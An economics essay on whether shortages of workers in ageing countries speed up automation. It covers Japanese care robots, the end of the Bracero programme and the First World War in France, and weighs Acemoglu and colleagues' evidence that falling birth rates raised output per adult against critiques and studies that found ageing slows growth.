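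Japan has tried to meet this demand with robots for longer than most countries, and its government subsidises the robots. They include transfer aids, some wearable, that help staff lift and move residents, and monitoring devices that alert staff when a resident needs attention. Care homes buy them for particular tasks, and none can do all of a carer's work.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses regional differences in Japan's robot subsidies to estimate how robots affect staffing in nursing homes. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because homes that buy robots may be richer or shorter of staff. If a home bought robots only because its region offered generous subsidies, any later change in its staffing is probably due to the robots. The method fails if regions offered larger subsidies because their staff shortages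 were worse.

They found that robots made it easier for homes to retain staff, and that the homes employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. An earlier version of the study, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses, which the economists interpret as a sign that the work had become easier.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a companion study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, looked at how staff spent their time. Homes that adopted robots shifted care workers' effort towards "human touch" tasks, used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, the sores that come from lying too long in one position. Employment and retention rose most in homes with monitoring robots and among staff without regular contracts. These are associations, which might arise because better-run homes both buy robots and treat residents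 well.

Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account of the research, presents the lack of displacement as good news. It is good for care workers and residents, but ambiguous for economic growth. A home that hires more people after buying robots eases its own shortage by drawing on the same shrinking workforce as other employers. The country gains workers only if the new staff would otherwise not have worked, as may be true of some people on flexible contracts, or if those who stay would have left work altogether. To offset a fall in the number of workers, robots have to let each carer look after more residents. Lee and colleagues' finding that productivity was higher in homes with robots is therefore more relevant to growth.

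Other evidence from Japan is less encouraging. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites reports that few care homes have adopted such equipment and that about half of those that have it do not seem to use it effectively. Its own case study found that equipment for transferring residents gave carers more time to talk to them, but the homes in such studies had help from researchers, which most homes lack.

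Robots also create work. The review *Retaining Healthcare Workers* describes two studies of nurses and robots. In one, nurses who felt that robots let them concentrate on their main duties were more satisfied with their jobs, and satisfied nurses were less inclined to leave. In the other, nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running were under more time pressure and left more care undone. Both studies report correlations, and the effects are modest.

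Hands-on care is therefore the main kind of unfilled work that AI's progress in 2026 has not reached. Agents can now complete many freelance computer projects to a professional standard, but by the OECD's measure AI is still much further from doing physical work that varies from case to case. Robots could improve quickly if the methods that improved software agents also work for them. They would still spread more slowly than software, because manufacturers have to build each one and nursing homes have to pay for it, install it and train staff.

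### Whether displaced workers can move

The usual reply is that AI does not need to do the care work. If it takes over office tasks, the displaced workers can retrain as carers, and the economy gets the larger gains in the tables above.

Prices should encourage workers to move into hands-on jobs. In the example where AI doubles office productivity and nobody moves, hands-on workers would earn twice as much as office workers, a strong reason to switch. In practice this incentive is weaker in care, because governments pay for much of it. In Japan, public insurance covers most long-term care at fees the government sets, so a shortage raises wages only if the government agrees to pay more. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, which examines the training of Japanese care workers, lists low pay, night shifts and hard physical work among the reasons people avoid the job. An office worker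 who retrains as a carer today may well take a pay cut.

Age is the other obstacle. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, measured how often American men of different ages changed jobs between 2010 and 2019. Men aged 55 to 69 changed employer, industry and occupation less often than men aged 21 to 34 or 35 to 54. They were also less likely to lose or leave a job, but those who did took longer to find another. Young graduates without work took just under three months on average to find a job, and older graduates took about two months longer. Pizzinelli and Tavares report the same patterns for women.

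Older people move less partly by choice. An experienced manager near the top of the pay scale has little reason to start again, so low rates of movement in ordinary times do not prove that older people cannot move when their jobs disappear. But retraining also pays less the older someone is. If a course costs $40,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $3,000 a year, a 30-year-old who retires at 65 earns $105,000 in extra pay, while a 55-year-old who retires at the same age earns only $30,000, less than the cost of the course.

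The pattern extends beyond the United States. The OECD finds that people aged 45 to 64 change jobs less often than the workforce as a whole in almost every member country, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as exceptions. Aitken, writing for the OECD, adds that older workers often get much less training and that employers hesitate to hire them. André and Schief warn that the benefits of AI depend on people changing jobs and learning new skills, and on new firms replacing old ones, all of which may happen less in ageing societies.

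Some historical evidence supports the optimists. Pizzinelli (2025), in slides on the same research, found that during the automation of 1980 to 2000, when manufacturing and routine jobs declined sharply, workers who were in mid-career or older in 1980 mostly moved to other industries. Low monthly rates of movement can add up to a large change over twenty years. That period is an imperfect guide, though, because the American workforce was younger then and still growing.

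Older workers may not need to change occupations. Pizzinelli and Tavares find that a larger share of them than of younger workers are already in occupations that AI is likely to complement. Many of these jobs pay well, require little physical effort and can be done from home, which could persuade some people to retire later, although Pizzinelli notes that the jobs are also more stressful. Their extra years of work would raise output but do little to increase the supply of nurses.

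People who have not yet chosen an occupation are the easiest to redirect. Young workers change jobs most readily, and if AI does the work of junior bankers, some would-be bankers may train as nurses instead, with nobody having to retrain. But if office workers are spread evenly over the ages of 20 to 64, about one in 45 retires each year, so 50 office workers would take roughly fifteen years to fall by the 17 in the example, even if offices hired nobody. An office workforce as young as the one in finance would shrink more slowly. Hospitals and care homes would meanwhile compete for fewer school-leavers each year, both to replace retiring staff and to expand.

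## Why a shortage of workers can speed up automation

Hospitals and factories that compete for fewer school-leavers have to pay them more, and higher pay makes more machines worth buying. If a shortage of workers leads firms to automate, a country that loses more workers also gets more new technology, which makes up for part of the loss. Economists call this induced innovation. Forecasts of what AI will add to growth usually leave it out, treating technical progress as independent of how many workers a country has.

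### From higher wages to new machines

Suppose a machine that packs boxes costs a warehouse $90,000 a year and does the work of two people. If packers earn $40,000 a year, two of them cost $80,000, so the warehouse keeps them. When young workers become scarce and a packer's pay rises to $50,000, the machine is $10,000 a year cheaper than two packers. The warehouse buys one, and so do others in the same position. With more buyers, the manufacturer has a reason to develop a better machine, say one that costs $70,000 a year. That is less than two packers cost even at the old wage, so warehouses with no shortage buy it too.

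Adoption, meaning the purchase of a machine that already exists, can respond to a shortage within a season or two. Invention takes years.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the number of people aged 20 to 45 starts to shrink about twenty years after births fall, while the number aged 45 to 70 hardly changes for about fifty years. Industrial machines can do more of the work of younger people than of older people, so the shortage of young workers arises mainly in tasks that firms can automate.

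A shortage of workers can raise wages enough that employers try labour-saving machines, as happened in some regions of Britain during the wars around 1800. The army and navy took so many men that one observer in Yorkshire reported a rise of 20 to 25 per cent in farm wages. *Where have all the workers gone?*, a Broadstreet blog post, reports that wages were higher where recruitment was heavier, based on data from more than 20,000 pages of parliamentary reports.

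### Hicks, Habakkuk and a missing condition

John Hicks argued in 1932 that the scarcity and price of labour and capital influence what people invent. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used this idea to explain why the United States adopted labour-saving machinery faster than Britain in the nineteenth century, when American labour was scarcer. Robert Allen later argued that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high. Economists have since found that cotton shortages during the American Civil War and high energy prices influenced invention in similar ways. In his lectures at the Collège de France (2025), Philippe Aghion describes scarcity, competition and regulation as pressures that firms innovate to escape.

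A weakness of the historical comparisons is that high wages can result from good machinery as well as cause it, since more productive workers can earn more. The theory was also incomplete, because a firm gains as much from saving a dollar on fuel or rent as from saving a dollar on wages, and a firm with fewer workers has less use for some kinds of equipment. A shortage of labour could therefore slow innovation as well as speed it up.

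Acemoglu showed in 2010 that a shortage of workers encourages labour-saving technologies, which lower the value of one more worker, and discourages labour-complementary technologies, which raise it.

Suppose the hundredth worker at a warehouse adds $40,000 a year to output if there is no packing machine, but only $30,000 if there is one, because the machine leaves less for that worker to do. With only 99 workers, the warehouse loses $40,000 of output a year without the machine and $30,000 with it. The machine is therefore worth $10,000 a year more to a warehouse with 99 workers than to one with 100.

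If the warehouse buys forklifts, which need drivers, rather than the packing machine, the hundredth worker adds $50,000 instead of $40,000. By the same arithmetic, the forklifts are worth $10,000 a year less to the warehouse with 99 workers than to the one with 100.

Many improvements are worth less when there are fewer workers to use them. Software that makes every worker 5 per cent more productive, for example, is worth less to a firm with 90 workers than to one with 100. Labour-saving technology is a narrower category, which includes automation. In the usual economic models of automation, machines take over tasks that younger workers did, which lowers the value of one more young worker. In these models, the gains go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers.

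### How much of the loss technology can replace

A labour-saving technology only reduces the damage if the response is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues express the total effect of losing workers in one formula:

% change in output for a 1% change in labour = labour share × [1 − (ε_Lθ ÷ ε_θθ)]

Here θ (theta) measures how advanced technology is, and the two elasticities describe what happens when θ rises by 1 per cent:

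- ε_Lθ is the percentage by which the value of one more worker falls. It is positive for labour-saving technology and negative for labour-complementary technology.
- ε_θθ is the percentage by which the value of a further advance falls. It is always positive, because firms automate the most rewarding tasks first and each later step brings less.

The 1 in the brackets is the direct loss of labour, and the ratio is the response of technology. ε_Lθ measures how much more valuable a further advance in technology becomes when workers leave. Developers then improve the technology until another advance is no longer worth its cost. If ε_θθ is small, the value of further advances falls slowly, so developers improve the technology more before they stop.

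Suppose the labour share is 0.6 and a country loses 10 per cent of its workers. If ε_Lθ is 0.4 and ε_θθ is 0.8, the ratio is 0.5 and the bracket is also 0.5. Output falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3 per cent, which is half the direct loss. If ε_Lθ is 1.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the bracket is −0.5, so output rises by 3 per cent. Output rises whenever ε_Lθ is larger than ε_θθ.

| Effect of losing 10% of workers | ε_Lθ | ε_θθ | Output | Output per worker |
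|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-complementary technology | −0.4 | 0.8 | −9% | +1% |
| Technology does not respond | 0 | 0.8 | −6% | +4% |
| Labour-saving, weak response | 0.4 | 0.8 | −3% | +8% |
| Labour-saving, exact offset | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | +11% |
| Labour-saving, strong response | 1.2 | 0.8 | +3% | +14% |
| Solow model, long run | – | – | −10% | 0% |

The formula is exact only for small changes, so the figures for a 10 per cent loss are approximate. It also holds the stock of ordinary capital fixed. In the model, "labour" means younger workers, whose share of national income is below 0.6. With a share of 0.3, every effect on output in the first five rows would be half as large.

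In the last row, Solow's standard growth model, technology does not depend on the number of workers, and capital eventually shrinks in proportion to the workforce, which adds another 4 per cent to the direct loss of 6 per cent. If technology is labour-saving, capital grows instead, because automation raises the return on it and investors build more. Economists can test the two models by checking whether investment rises or falls after births decline. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that it rises, and that over the past seventy years the whole response was about large enough to fully offset the loss from a smaller workforce.

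In the model, losing workers can raise output because developers otherwise stop improving machines too early. A company that designs a better machine pays the whole cost of the design but collects at most a quarter of the extra output, because its customers keep the rest. Many advances that would benefit the country are therefore unprofitable, and a shortage of workers makes some of them profitable.

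If developers collected the full benefit of a new technology, they would already have automated as much as was worthwhile. A shortage of workers would still speed up automation, but the country would always have less left after paying for it. Whether scarcity makes a country richer therefore depends on how much of the benefit developers fail to capture. Market size matters too, since a developer with fewer customers has less reason to pay for research.

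### Robots in ageing countries

Industrial robots are a good test because they clearly replace manual work. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries ageing faster adopted more robots and other automation technology and patented more of it. They estimate that ageing alone accounts for 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Within the United States, industry invested more in robots in metropolitan areas that were ageing faster.

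Countries that age quickly may use more robots for unrelated reasons. Japan and Germany, for example, have old populations but also large car industries, which would use many robots anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared industries. If a shortage of production workers causes automation, the response should be strongest in industries that employ many middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual production work, and in industries with tasks that machines can do. They found both patterns. Productivity also rose, and the labour share fell, in the industries easiest to automate relative to the others.

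Faster growth in those industries does not show that ageing made whole economies more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) noted in an earlier version of the article that ageing could, in theory, raise or lower overall productivity.

### Tomatoes, strawberries and the end of the Bracero programme

A sudden policy change gives clearer evidence of cause than a comparison of countries. Starting in 1942, the Bracero programme brought Mexicans to the United States for seasonal work, mostly on farms. At its height in the mid-1950s, it brought almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise the wages of American farm workers.

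In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used government archives to count the braceros employed in each state. They compared six states where braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers, including California and Texas, with states that had few or none. Standard theory predicted that in a state where braceros were 30 per cent of the workforce, losing them would raise farm wages by about 12 per cent if farms could change nothing, and by about 3 per cent if they could buy more of the equipment they already used.

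Contrary to both predictions, the states that lost the most workers did not see farm wages rise faster than other states did, and their farms did not hire more Americans.

After the bracero programme ended in 1964, California's tomato growers very quickly adopted harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output. The machines had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had them. Growers in Ohio, where the end of the programme had almost no effect, did not adopt them as quickly. Inventors also responded by patenting more new technology for the crops that had relied most on braceros, and the difference lasted more than 15 years.

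Automation can happen without higher wages, as it did here, even if the theory is right that higher wages cause automation. Suppose, as an invented example, that picking a tonne of tomatoes takes 10 hours by hand, or 5 hours and $7 of machinery. At a wage of $1.40 an hour, both methods cost $14. If the wage rises by even a cent, the machine becomes cheaper and growers switch to it, which halves the labour needed for each tonne they switch. If growers lose 30 per cent of their workers, they can harvest the same crop by picking 60 per cent of it by machine, and the wage stays at $1.40. The wage can rise above that only once growers pick the whole crop by machine.

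In this example, the growers harvest as many tomatoes as before, but national income does not fully recover. The machinery costs the growers exactly what they save in wages, and the people who make it could have produced something else. For national income to recover, the new machines have to be clearly better than the old method, as later harvesters may have been.

No comparable machines existed for most of the other crops that braceros had picked, including strawberries, lettuce, asparagus and melons. Clemens and colleagues followed six such crops and found that production of five fell sharply and lastingly, relative to states that had not used braceros. For cotton and tomatoes, which machines could pick, the falls were small and brief.

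Two other explanations do not fit the evidence well. One is that braceros stayed on illegally, which would have hidden the shortage, but Mexican records show that more than 99.5 per cent of those who came in 1963 and 1964 went home. The other is that farmers let the programme end because they already planned to mechanise, but members of Congress from the states that used most braceros supported it to the end, and the votes that killed it came from states that did not depend on it.

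### French counties after the First World War

The end of the Bracero programme mainly led growers to adopt machines that already existed. The First World War offers a test of whether a shortage of workers also leads to new inventions, because some French counties lost many more young men than others, partly by chance. *Escaping Labor Scarcity* (Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres, 2025) uses these differences to estimate how the losses affected patents. Counties with heavier losses patented more after the war, mostly in labour-saving technology, but only where people had been well educated before it. By the paper's estimate, the losses led to about 6,000 extra patents over 15 years, roughly as many as inventors filed in one average year. The extra patents each year were therefore about 7 per cent of average annual patenting, a modest effect for one of the worst losses of young men in modern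 history.

The role of education in invention suggests that a shortage of workers gives people a reason to invent but not the ability. The rich countries that are currently ageing have that ability. Many poorer countries with falling birth rates have less of it and would depend more on imported machines.

French employers also found other workers. Boehnke and Gay (2020), in *The Missing Men*, show that more women took jobs where more men had died, and that the increase lasted throughout the interwar period. They attribute it mainly to widows who had lost income and single women with fewer men to marry, and much less to employers seeking substitutes for men. Immigration also eased the shortage, with the share of non-citizens in the French population rising from 2.9 per cent in 1911 to 6.6 per cent in 1931, according to the book chapter *State, Society, and Supplemental Labor, 1880–1918*. Both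 responses reduced the shortage and so probably weakened the incentive to automate.

A shortage of workers can also slow the adoption of new technology. *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation* (2024) compares parts of France that lost more or fewer people to cholera in 1832, 1849 and 1854. In the short run, places with more deaths adopted more new technology in agriculture but less in industry. Theory predicts this pattern if farm machines of the time replaced workers while factory machines needed workers to run them, although the deaths could also have hurt industry in other ways.

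Epidemics and wars remove workers suddenly, whereas falling births give employers about twenty years' notice. That leaves more time to develop machines but creates less urgency, so the estimates from France may be too high or too low for today's ageing countries.

### Is AI labour-saving or labour-complementary?

AI can be labour-saving for some workers and labour-complementary for others. An AI agent that completes a freelance project on its own lowers the value of hiring one more freelancer. An AI assistant that helps a nurse with records and prescriptions lets the nurse care for more patients, which usually raises the value of hiring one more nurse.

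AI that helps people work can still be labour-saving if customers do not want much more of what those workers produce. If an AI assistant doubles the number of tax returns each adviser can prepare, and people need only one return a year, firms need half as many advisers. If it doubles the output of each programmer and firms want far more software, an additional programmer may be worth more than before.

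The evidence suggests that AI is labour-saving for young office workers. André and Schief found that exposure to automation alone is highest among the young and falls with age. If so, a shortage of graduates makes AI more valuable to banks and law firms, and fast-ageing countries would probably adopt it sooner than others. Forecasts based on the American economy, whose workforce is shrinking less, would then underestimate how quickly firms in Japan or South Korea will adopt it.

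The gain would come mostly from adoption, because the leading AI developers sell to the whole world and a shortage of workers in South Korea has little influence on what they invent. Wages might rise little, as they did on American farms after 1964, and more of the income would go to the owners of capital. Total output would hold up only if automation responded strongly enough to the shortage, with ε_Lθ at least as large as ε_θθ. Nobody can yet measure either number for AI.

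Where AI complements workers, a shrinking workforce reduces the return on it. A company that sells an assistant for nurses at a fixed price per user earns 10 per cent less when hospitals have 10 per cent fewer nurses, so it has less reason to improve the assistant. Output then falls by more than the loss of workers alone would cause, as in the first row of the table.

So far, firms seem to have adopted AI where it works best rather than where workers are scarcest. American computing and publishing firms use it far more than other businesses, and neither industry is known for an old workforce. Scarcity could still affect adoption within each industry. To test this, economists would have to compare firms that do the same work in regions that have lost different shares of their young workers, as Clemens and colleagues did with farms.

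Like the strawberry growers, nursing homes in 2026 have no machine that can do most of the work of their missing staff. A shortage makes a capable care robot more valuable to its inventor, but homes whose fees the government sets have little money to buy one. The growers could plant less, whereas nursing homes can cut their output only by turning people away or giving them worse care.

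## What seventy years of falling birth rates did to output

Birth rates have fallen at very different speeds in different countries since 1950, so economists can test whether economies make up for a shortage of workers. In the broadest test so far, *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with lower birth rates went on to produce more per adult, with no detectable loss of total output. Other economists doubt that low birth rates caused the extra output per adult, or that the pattern will hold at today's much lower rates.

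### Why births and not population growth

The simplest test would compare how fast countries' workforces and outputs grew. But a booming economy attracts migrants and can pay for better health care, so its workforce may grow because its output does. The growth of the working-age population has two parts:

growth of the working-age population ≈ birth rate 20 years earlier − exit rate

The exit rate covers deaths, net emigration and people who pass the upper age limit. Deaths and migration respond to the current economy, whereas the births happened twenty years earlier. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore related economic growth directly to past birth rates.

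They assume that parents in 1950 knew no more about growth after 1970 than an economist could predict from each country's income and population in 1970. This rules out the possibility that parents had fewer children because they foresaw a boom. But good schools or honest courts might lead to both smaller families and faster growth, in which case low birth rates would accompany growth without causing it.

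The main comparison covers 107 countries with more than a million people each, excluding tax havens such as Ireland and Singapore and countries in crisis such as Syria and Venezuela. It relates growth in GDP per adult aged 20 to 70 between 1970 and 2020 to the number of births per 100 people in 1950. It controls for each country's GDP per adult in 1970, since poor countries often catch up with rich ones, and for its numbers of people aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70.

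They made a similar comparison across 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work, relating birth rates in 1940 to the growth of weekly wages between 1960 and 2020. They held each zone's mix of workers by age, sex, race and education at its 1990 level, so that wages would not appear to rise merely because more graduates lived there.

### More output per adult, and an uncertain total

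A birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with GDP per adult 23 log points higher in 2020, or about 26 per cent. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is close to 1 per cent for small changes. The standard error, which measures how far chance may have moved the estimate, is 11 log points. The true figure usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between 1 and 45 log points.

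Over fifty years, 23 log points is an extra 0.46 percentage points of growth a year. In 1950 the American birth rate was 1.6 points below Mexico's, so by this estimate birth rates explain about three-quarters of the one-point gap in yearly growth between the two countries. That leaves only a quarter of the gap for every other difference between them, which is a reason to suspect the estimate is too high.

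The timing fits a causal effect better. Birth rates had no visible relationship with GDP per adult until the children reached working age. The gap then widened to 22 log points after twenty years and 29 after forty. But when the economists added birth rates from 1930 and 1940, a relationship did appear before the children could work. They suspect this is partly because poorer countries failed to register many births at the time.

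The evidence on total GDP is less precise. The table shows the differences by 2020, in log points, associated with a birth rate one point lower in 1950. The last column gives the range within two standard errors.

| | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 20 to 70 | about −25 | – |
| GDP per adult | +23 | +1 to +45 |
| Total GDP | −2 | −29 to +25 |

If neither technology nor capital responded, 25 log points fewer adults would reduce total GDP by about 15 log points (25 × 0.6). GDP per adult would still rise by about 10, because fewer people would share the same machines and buildings, so higher GDP per adult is weak evidence that technology responded. The finding that total GDP held up is stronger evidence, but the range around that estimate includes a loss of 15. It even includes a loss of 25, which Solow's growth model predicts once capital has shrunk along with the workforce.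 Smith makes this objection in general terms, arguing that the economists should say they cannot find a negative effect on total GDP, instead of saying there is none.

Splitting the fifty years into two 25-year periods more than doubles the number of observations and gives stronger evidence. In this comparison, a birth rate one point lower was associated with total GDP 13 log points higher, with a standard error of 6. Allowing for differences between world regions reduces the gain to 7 log points, with a standard error of 7. These estimates make a loss as large as fewer workers alone would cause unlikely.

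### Adding up the offset

For total GDP to stay level, something had to replace the output of the missing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues worked out how much, using the thirty years after a smaller generation begins to reach working age. By then, a birth rate one point lower has made the working-age population about 16 log points smaller. With a labour share of 0.6, the direct loss of output is

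0.6 × 16 = 9.6 log points

They then estimated how TFP responded. Over the same thirty years, a birth rate one point lower was associated with TFP 15 log points higher, more than enough to offset the loss. These figures imply that total GDP should have risen by about 5 log points, even before counting any extra capital. The estimates of total GDP are too imprecise to confirm or refute a gain of that size.

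Because TFP is a residual, the 15 log points may include more than better technology. A regression limited to 96 countries over 1990–2020 gives 24. The effect on TFP is clearly positive across countries, but its size depends on the method.

American commuting zones need a smaller offset than countries do, because their birth rates drift back towards the average faster. Thirty years after the smaller generation starts work, employment is only about 7 per cent lower, so the direct loss of output is about 4.2 per cent. Wages rose by 15 log points over sixty years where the birth rate had been one point lower, and total earnings did not detectably change.

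Capital also rose where birth rates were lower, which the automation theory predicts and Solow's model does not. But the estimates are noisy, and those for American industries are usually indistinguishable from zero.

Patents give more direct evidence that technology changed. Acemoglu and colleagues counted foreign patents registered in the United States, so that every country faced the same patent office, and gave more weight to patents that were cited often. Countries with lower birth rates had a larger share of patents in labour-intensive industries, in computing and information technology, and in automation, which the researchers identified by comparing patent texts with descriptions of job tasks. Only the result for computing is clearly larger than chance would explain, and not all computing patents save labour. Patent counts also show where a technology was invented, which may be far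 from where it is used.

Low-birth countries also exported more high-tech goods. Within the United States, the economists report that workers in low-birth areas moved towards research-intensive industries and away from labour-intensive ones. A table in their appendix shows both effects with the opposite sign, perhaps because two columns are swapped, so the US result needs checking.

Three other possible explanations account for little of the gains in output per adult. Women were less likely to work in countries with lower birth rates, so the gains did not come from smaller families letting more women take jobs. Young adults in those countries had slightly less schooling, so smaller families do not seem to have led to better education there. In American commuting zones, the share of graduates did rise, by about two percentage points. Graduates earn about 75 log points more than other workers,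 so this explains about 1.5 of the more than 10 log points of wage growth. A faster move from farms to factories also explained little.

All this evidence is indirect, because the economists did not observe firms buying machines for lack of staff. Summaries of their work differ on how firmly they state the link to technology. *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, qualifies the link with "perhaps". *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), from the MIT research centre where two of the four economists work, presents it as established cause and effect. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

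### Soldiers and civilians

Acemoglu and colleagues compared civilian and military deaths in 31 countries during the Second World War to find out whether low-birth populations raised output by being smaller or by being older. Only military deaths, which were mostly of young men, clearly raised the average age of the surviving population.

Where military deaths were higher by 1 per cent of the pre-war population, GDP per head in 1985 was 9.1 log points higher (standard error 3.7). Where civilian deaths were higher by the same amount, it was 3.6 log points lower (standard error 2.7). This fits the theory that a shortage of young workers leads to labour-saving technology, but a smaller population does not.

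The result is fragile, however. Only 18 of the countries have data on age before the war, and among them the gain from military deaths falls to 4.5 log points, less than two standard errors from zero. An income gain of more than 9 per cent also seems far too large a response to the loss of 1 per cent of a population. The estimate may partly reflect other differences between countries. Germany, for example, lost millions of soldiers and then grew quickly with rebuilt factories and new political institutions. The comparison adjusts only for income in 1935, which cannot capture such changes.

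### How the estimate shrinks

Countries with low birth rates in 1950 differed from others in many ways that could have affected their growth. The table shows how the estimate changes when the economists adjust for some of these differences. Each figure is the gain, in log points, associated with a birth rate one point lower, measured in GDP per adult for countries and in wages for commuting zones. Standard errors are in brackets.

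| Also held constant | 107 countries, 1970–2020 | Countries, two 25-year periods | US commuting zones, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23 (11) | 22 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Schooling | 17 (11) | 18 (5) | 12 (3) |
| Urbanisation | 21 (11) | 21 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Region | 17 (12) | 15 (6) | 13 (3) |
| All of these | 4 (12) | 11 (6) | 7 (2) |

For commuting zones, the last row also allows for the shares of workers in manufacturing and farming.

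Smith warns that if differences economists can measure explain much of the gain, differences they cannot measure may explain the rest. He is surprised that Acemoglu and his coauthors did not allow for institutions, such as courts and property rights, since Acemoglu shared a Nobel prize for work on how institutions shape prosperity.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the fifty-year comparison cannot isolate the effect of birth rates when it includes all the controls together. This is only partly convincing. If the controls had left too little variation in birth rates to estimate the effect, the standard error should have risen sharply, but it rose only from 11 to 12 while the estimate fell from 23 to 4.

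A better defence is that birth rates differ most between world regions, so comparing countries only with their neighbours discards much of the useful evidence. Some of the growth attributed to region may also come from low birth rates, in which case 4 is too low, though 23 is probably too high. The range around 4 runs from about −20 to +28, which includes both zero and the original estimate.

Allowing each country its own long-run growth trend gives an estimated gain in output per adult of 9 log points over the 25-year periods, with a standard error of 8. On the country data alone, the gain is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain.

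### Whether talent moved between American cities

The result for commuting zones holds up better when controls are added, since even the smallest estimate in the table is more than three times its standard error. Smith objects, however, that American cities are not separate economies. Coastal cities such as New York, Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later. Wages there may have grown because firms automated when workers were scarce, or because talented people moved in after 1970 to work in technology and finance.

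If ambitious engineers leave Gary, Indiana, for Boston, and biotech firms open laboratories in Boston because the engineers are there, wages rise in Boston and stagnate in Gary, regardless of birth rates in 1940. Firms can also invent a robot in one city and use it in another. Smith notes that Detroit and other Midwestern factory towns are among the places with the most robots.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly account for sorting by comparing workers with the same education, though workers with the same degree can still differ greatly in productivity. They also allowed each commuting zone its own wage trend over two thirty-year periods, and the gain was still 9 log points, with a standard error of 2. That removes any sorting that continued at a steady pace from 1960 to 2020, but not sorting that sped up after 1970.

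Their other results also fit Smith's explanation. When every zone counts equally, the sixty-year gain falls from 15 log points to 5, because the effect is much stronger in large cities. Talented people have tended to move to large cities, but automation could also have been easier there, so the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

The gain is also smaller for income per head, which Smith thinks is what people ultimately care about, than for wages. Between 1980 and 2020, a birth rate one point lower was associated with wages 11 log points higher but income per head only 5 log points higher (standard error 3).

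### Robots that lower wages

Smith thinks that Acemoglu's warnings about automation are hard to reconcile with this study. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2017 that robots had lowered wages in American labour markets, and Acemoglu has since warned that AI could push down wages without raising productivity much. If automation adds little to productivity, it cannot make up for an ageing workforce.

Both findings on wages can be true because factories buy robots for different reasons. A factory that buys a robot because robots have become cheaper replaces people who wanted to keep their jobs, and their search for other work lowers wages. No one loses a job if the factory buys the robot because nobody applied for its vacancies. A study of places that adopted robots because they became cheaper would find lower wages, while wages could still rise where workers were already scarce.

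Acemoglu's low forecast is a more serious problem for anyone who expects AI to match past productivity gains. A birth rate one point lower went with a TFP gain of 15 log points over thirty years, or about 0.5 points a year. Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 points a year, about a seventh as much.

Smith also notes that the study could be used to argue against immigration, since young migrants would relieve the labor shortage that leads firms to automate. The study does not test this, because its method deliberately excludes migration.

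### Studies that found harm

Several economists have found that ageing slows growth, including Maestas, Mullen and Powell, who compared American states between 1980 and 2010 in a 2023 paper. Young people move to states with good jobs, which makes those states younger, so the three economists used only the ageing they could predict from each state's earlier age structure. If the share of people over 60 rose 10 log points faster over a decade, GDP per head grew 5.5 log points less.

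Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result exactly and then changed the method. The table shows the ten-year change in GDP per head, in log points, when the share of people over 60 rose 10 log points faster. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Change in GDP per head |
|---|---|
| As published | −5.5 (1.7) |
| Without controls for each state's mix of industries | −0.3 (2.5) |
| Without Alaska, Hawaii and Washington DC | −3.5 (2.5) |
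| Without either | +0.9 (2.9) |

They argue that 153 observations are too few to support a full set of industry controls, and the effect does disappear when those controls are removed. The objection based on leaving out the two states and the capital is weaker. Without them, the estimate shrinks by about a third and is no longer distinguishable from zero, but it still points to substantial harm.

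The harm that Maestas and her co-authors found appears only when controls are added, while other controls remove most of the gain that Acemoglu and his co-authors found across countries. In the commuting-zone results, which cover two thirty-year periods, adding industry controls reduces the gain from 11 log points to 7, and including all the other controls as well reduces it to 3.

The studies may also be measuring different things. A state where many people pass 60 is losing experienced workers, while a country with a low birth rate loses young ones first. Machines may replace a missing apprentice more easily than a missing foreman, in which case both studies could be right. The ageing countries of the 2030s will lose young and experienced workers at the same time.

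In a 2025 paper on Japan's long stagnation, Fumio Hayashi compared countries that already had low fertility and long lives. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the comparison for 52 such countries between 1990 and 2020. Where the ratio of people aged 50–79 to people aged 20–49 was 10 log points higher, GDP per head grew 0.37 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 0.11). Among rich countries and the fast-growing economies of East Asia, the difference was 0.44 points.

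They object that Hayashi relates output growth to the level of the age ratio, when they think he should use the change in the ratio. When they made that switch, the harm to growth disappeared. In the same 52 countries, a ratio that rose 10 log points more over the thirty years went with growth 0.04 points a year faster, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Whether to measure the level of the ratio or its change depends on how young people affect growth. If they do most of the research, as Hayashi argues, a country with few of them has fewer new ideas every year, and its growth stays slow for as long as they are scarce, so the level is the right measure. If firms respond to a shortage of young people by automating, each fall in their number brings a limited rise in output, so the change is the right measure. Acemoglu and colleagues point to evidence that young workers more often do manual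 work that machines can take over. This supports using the change, but a small number of young researchers could still matter a great deal.

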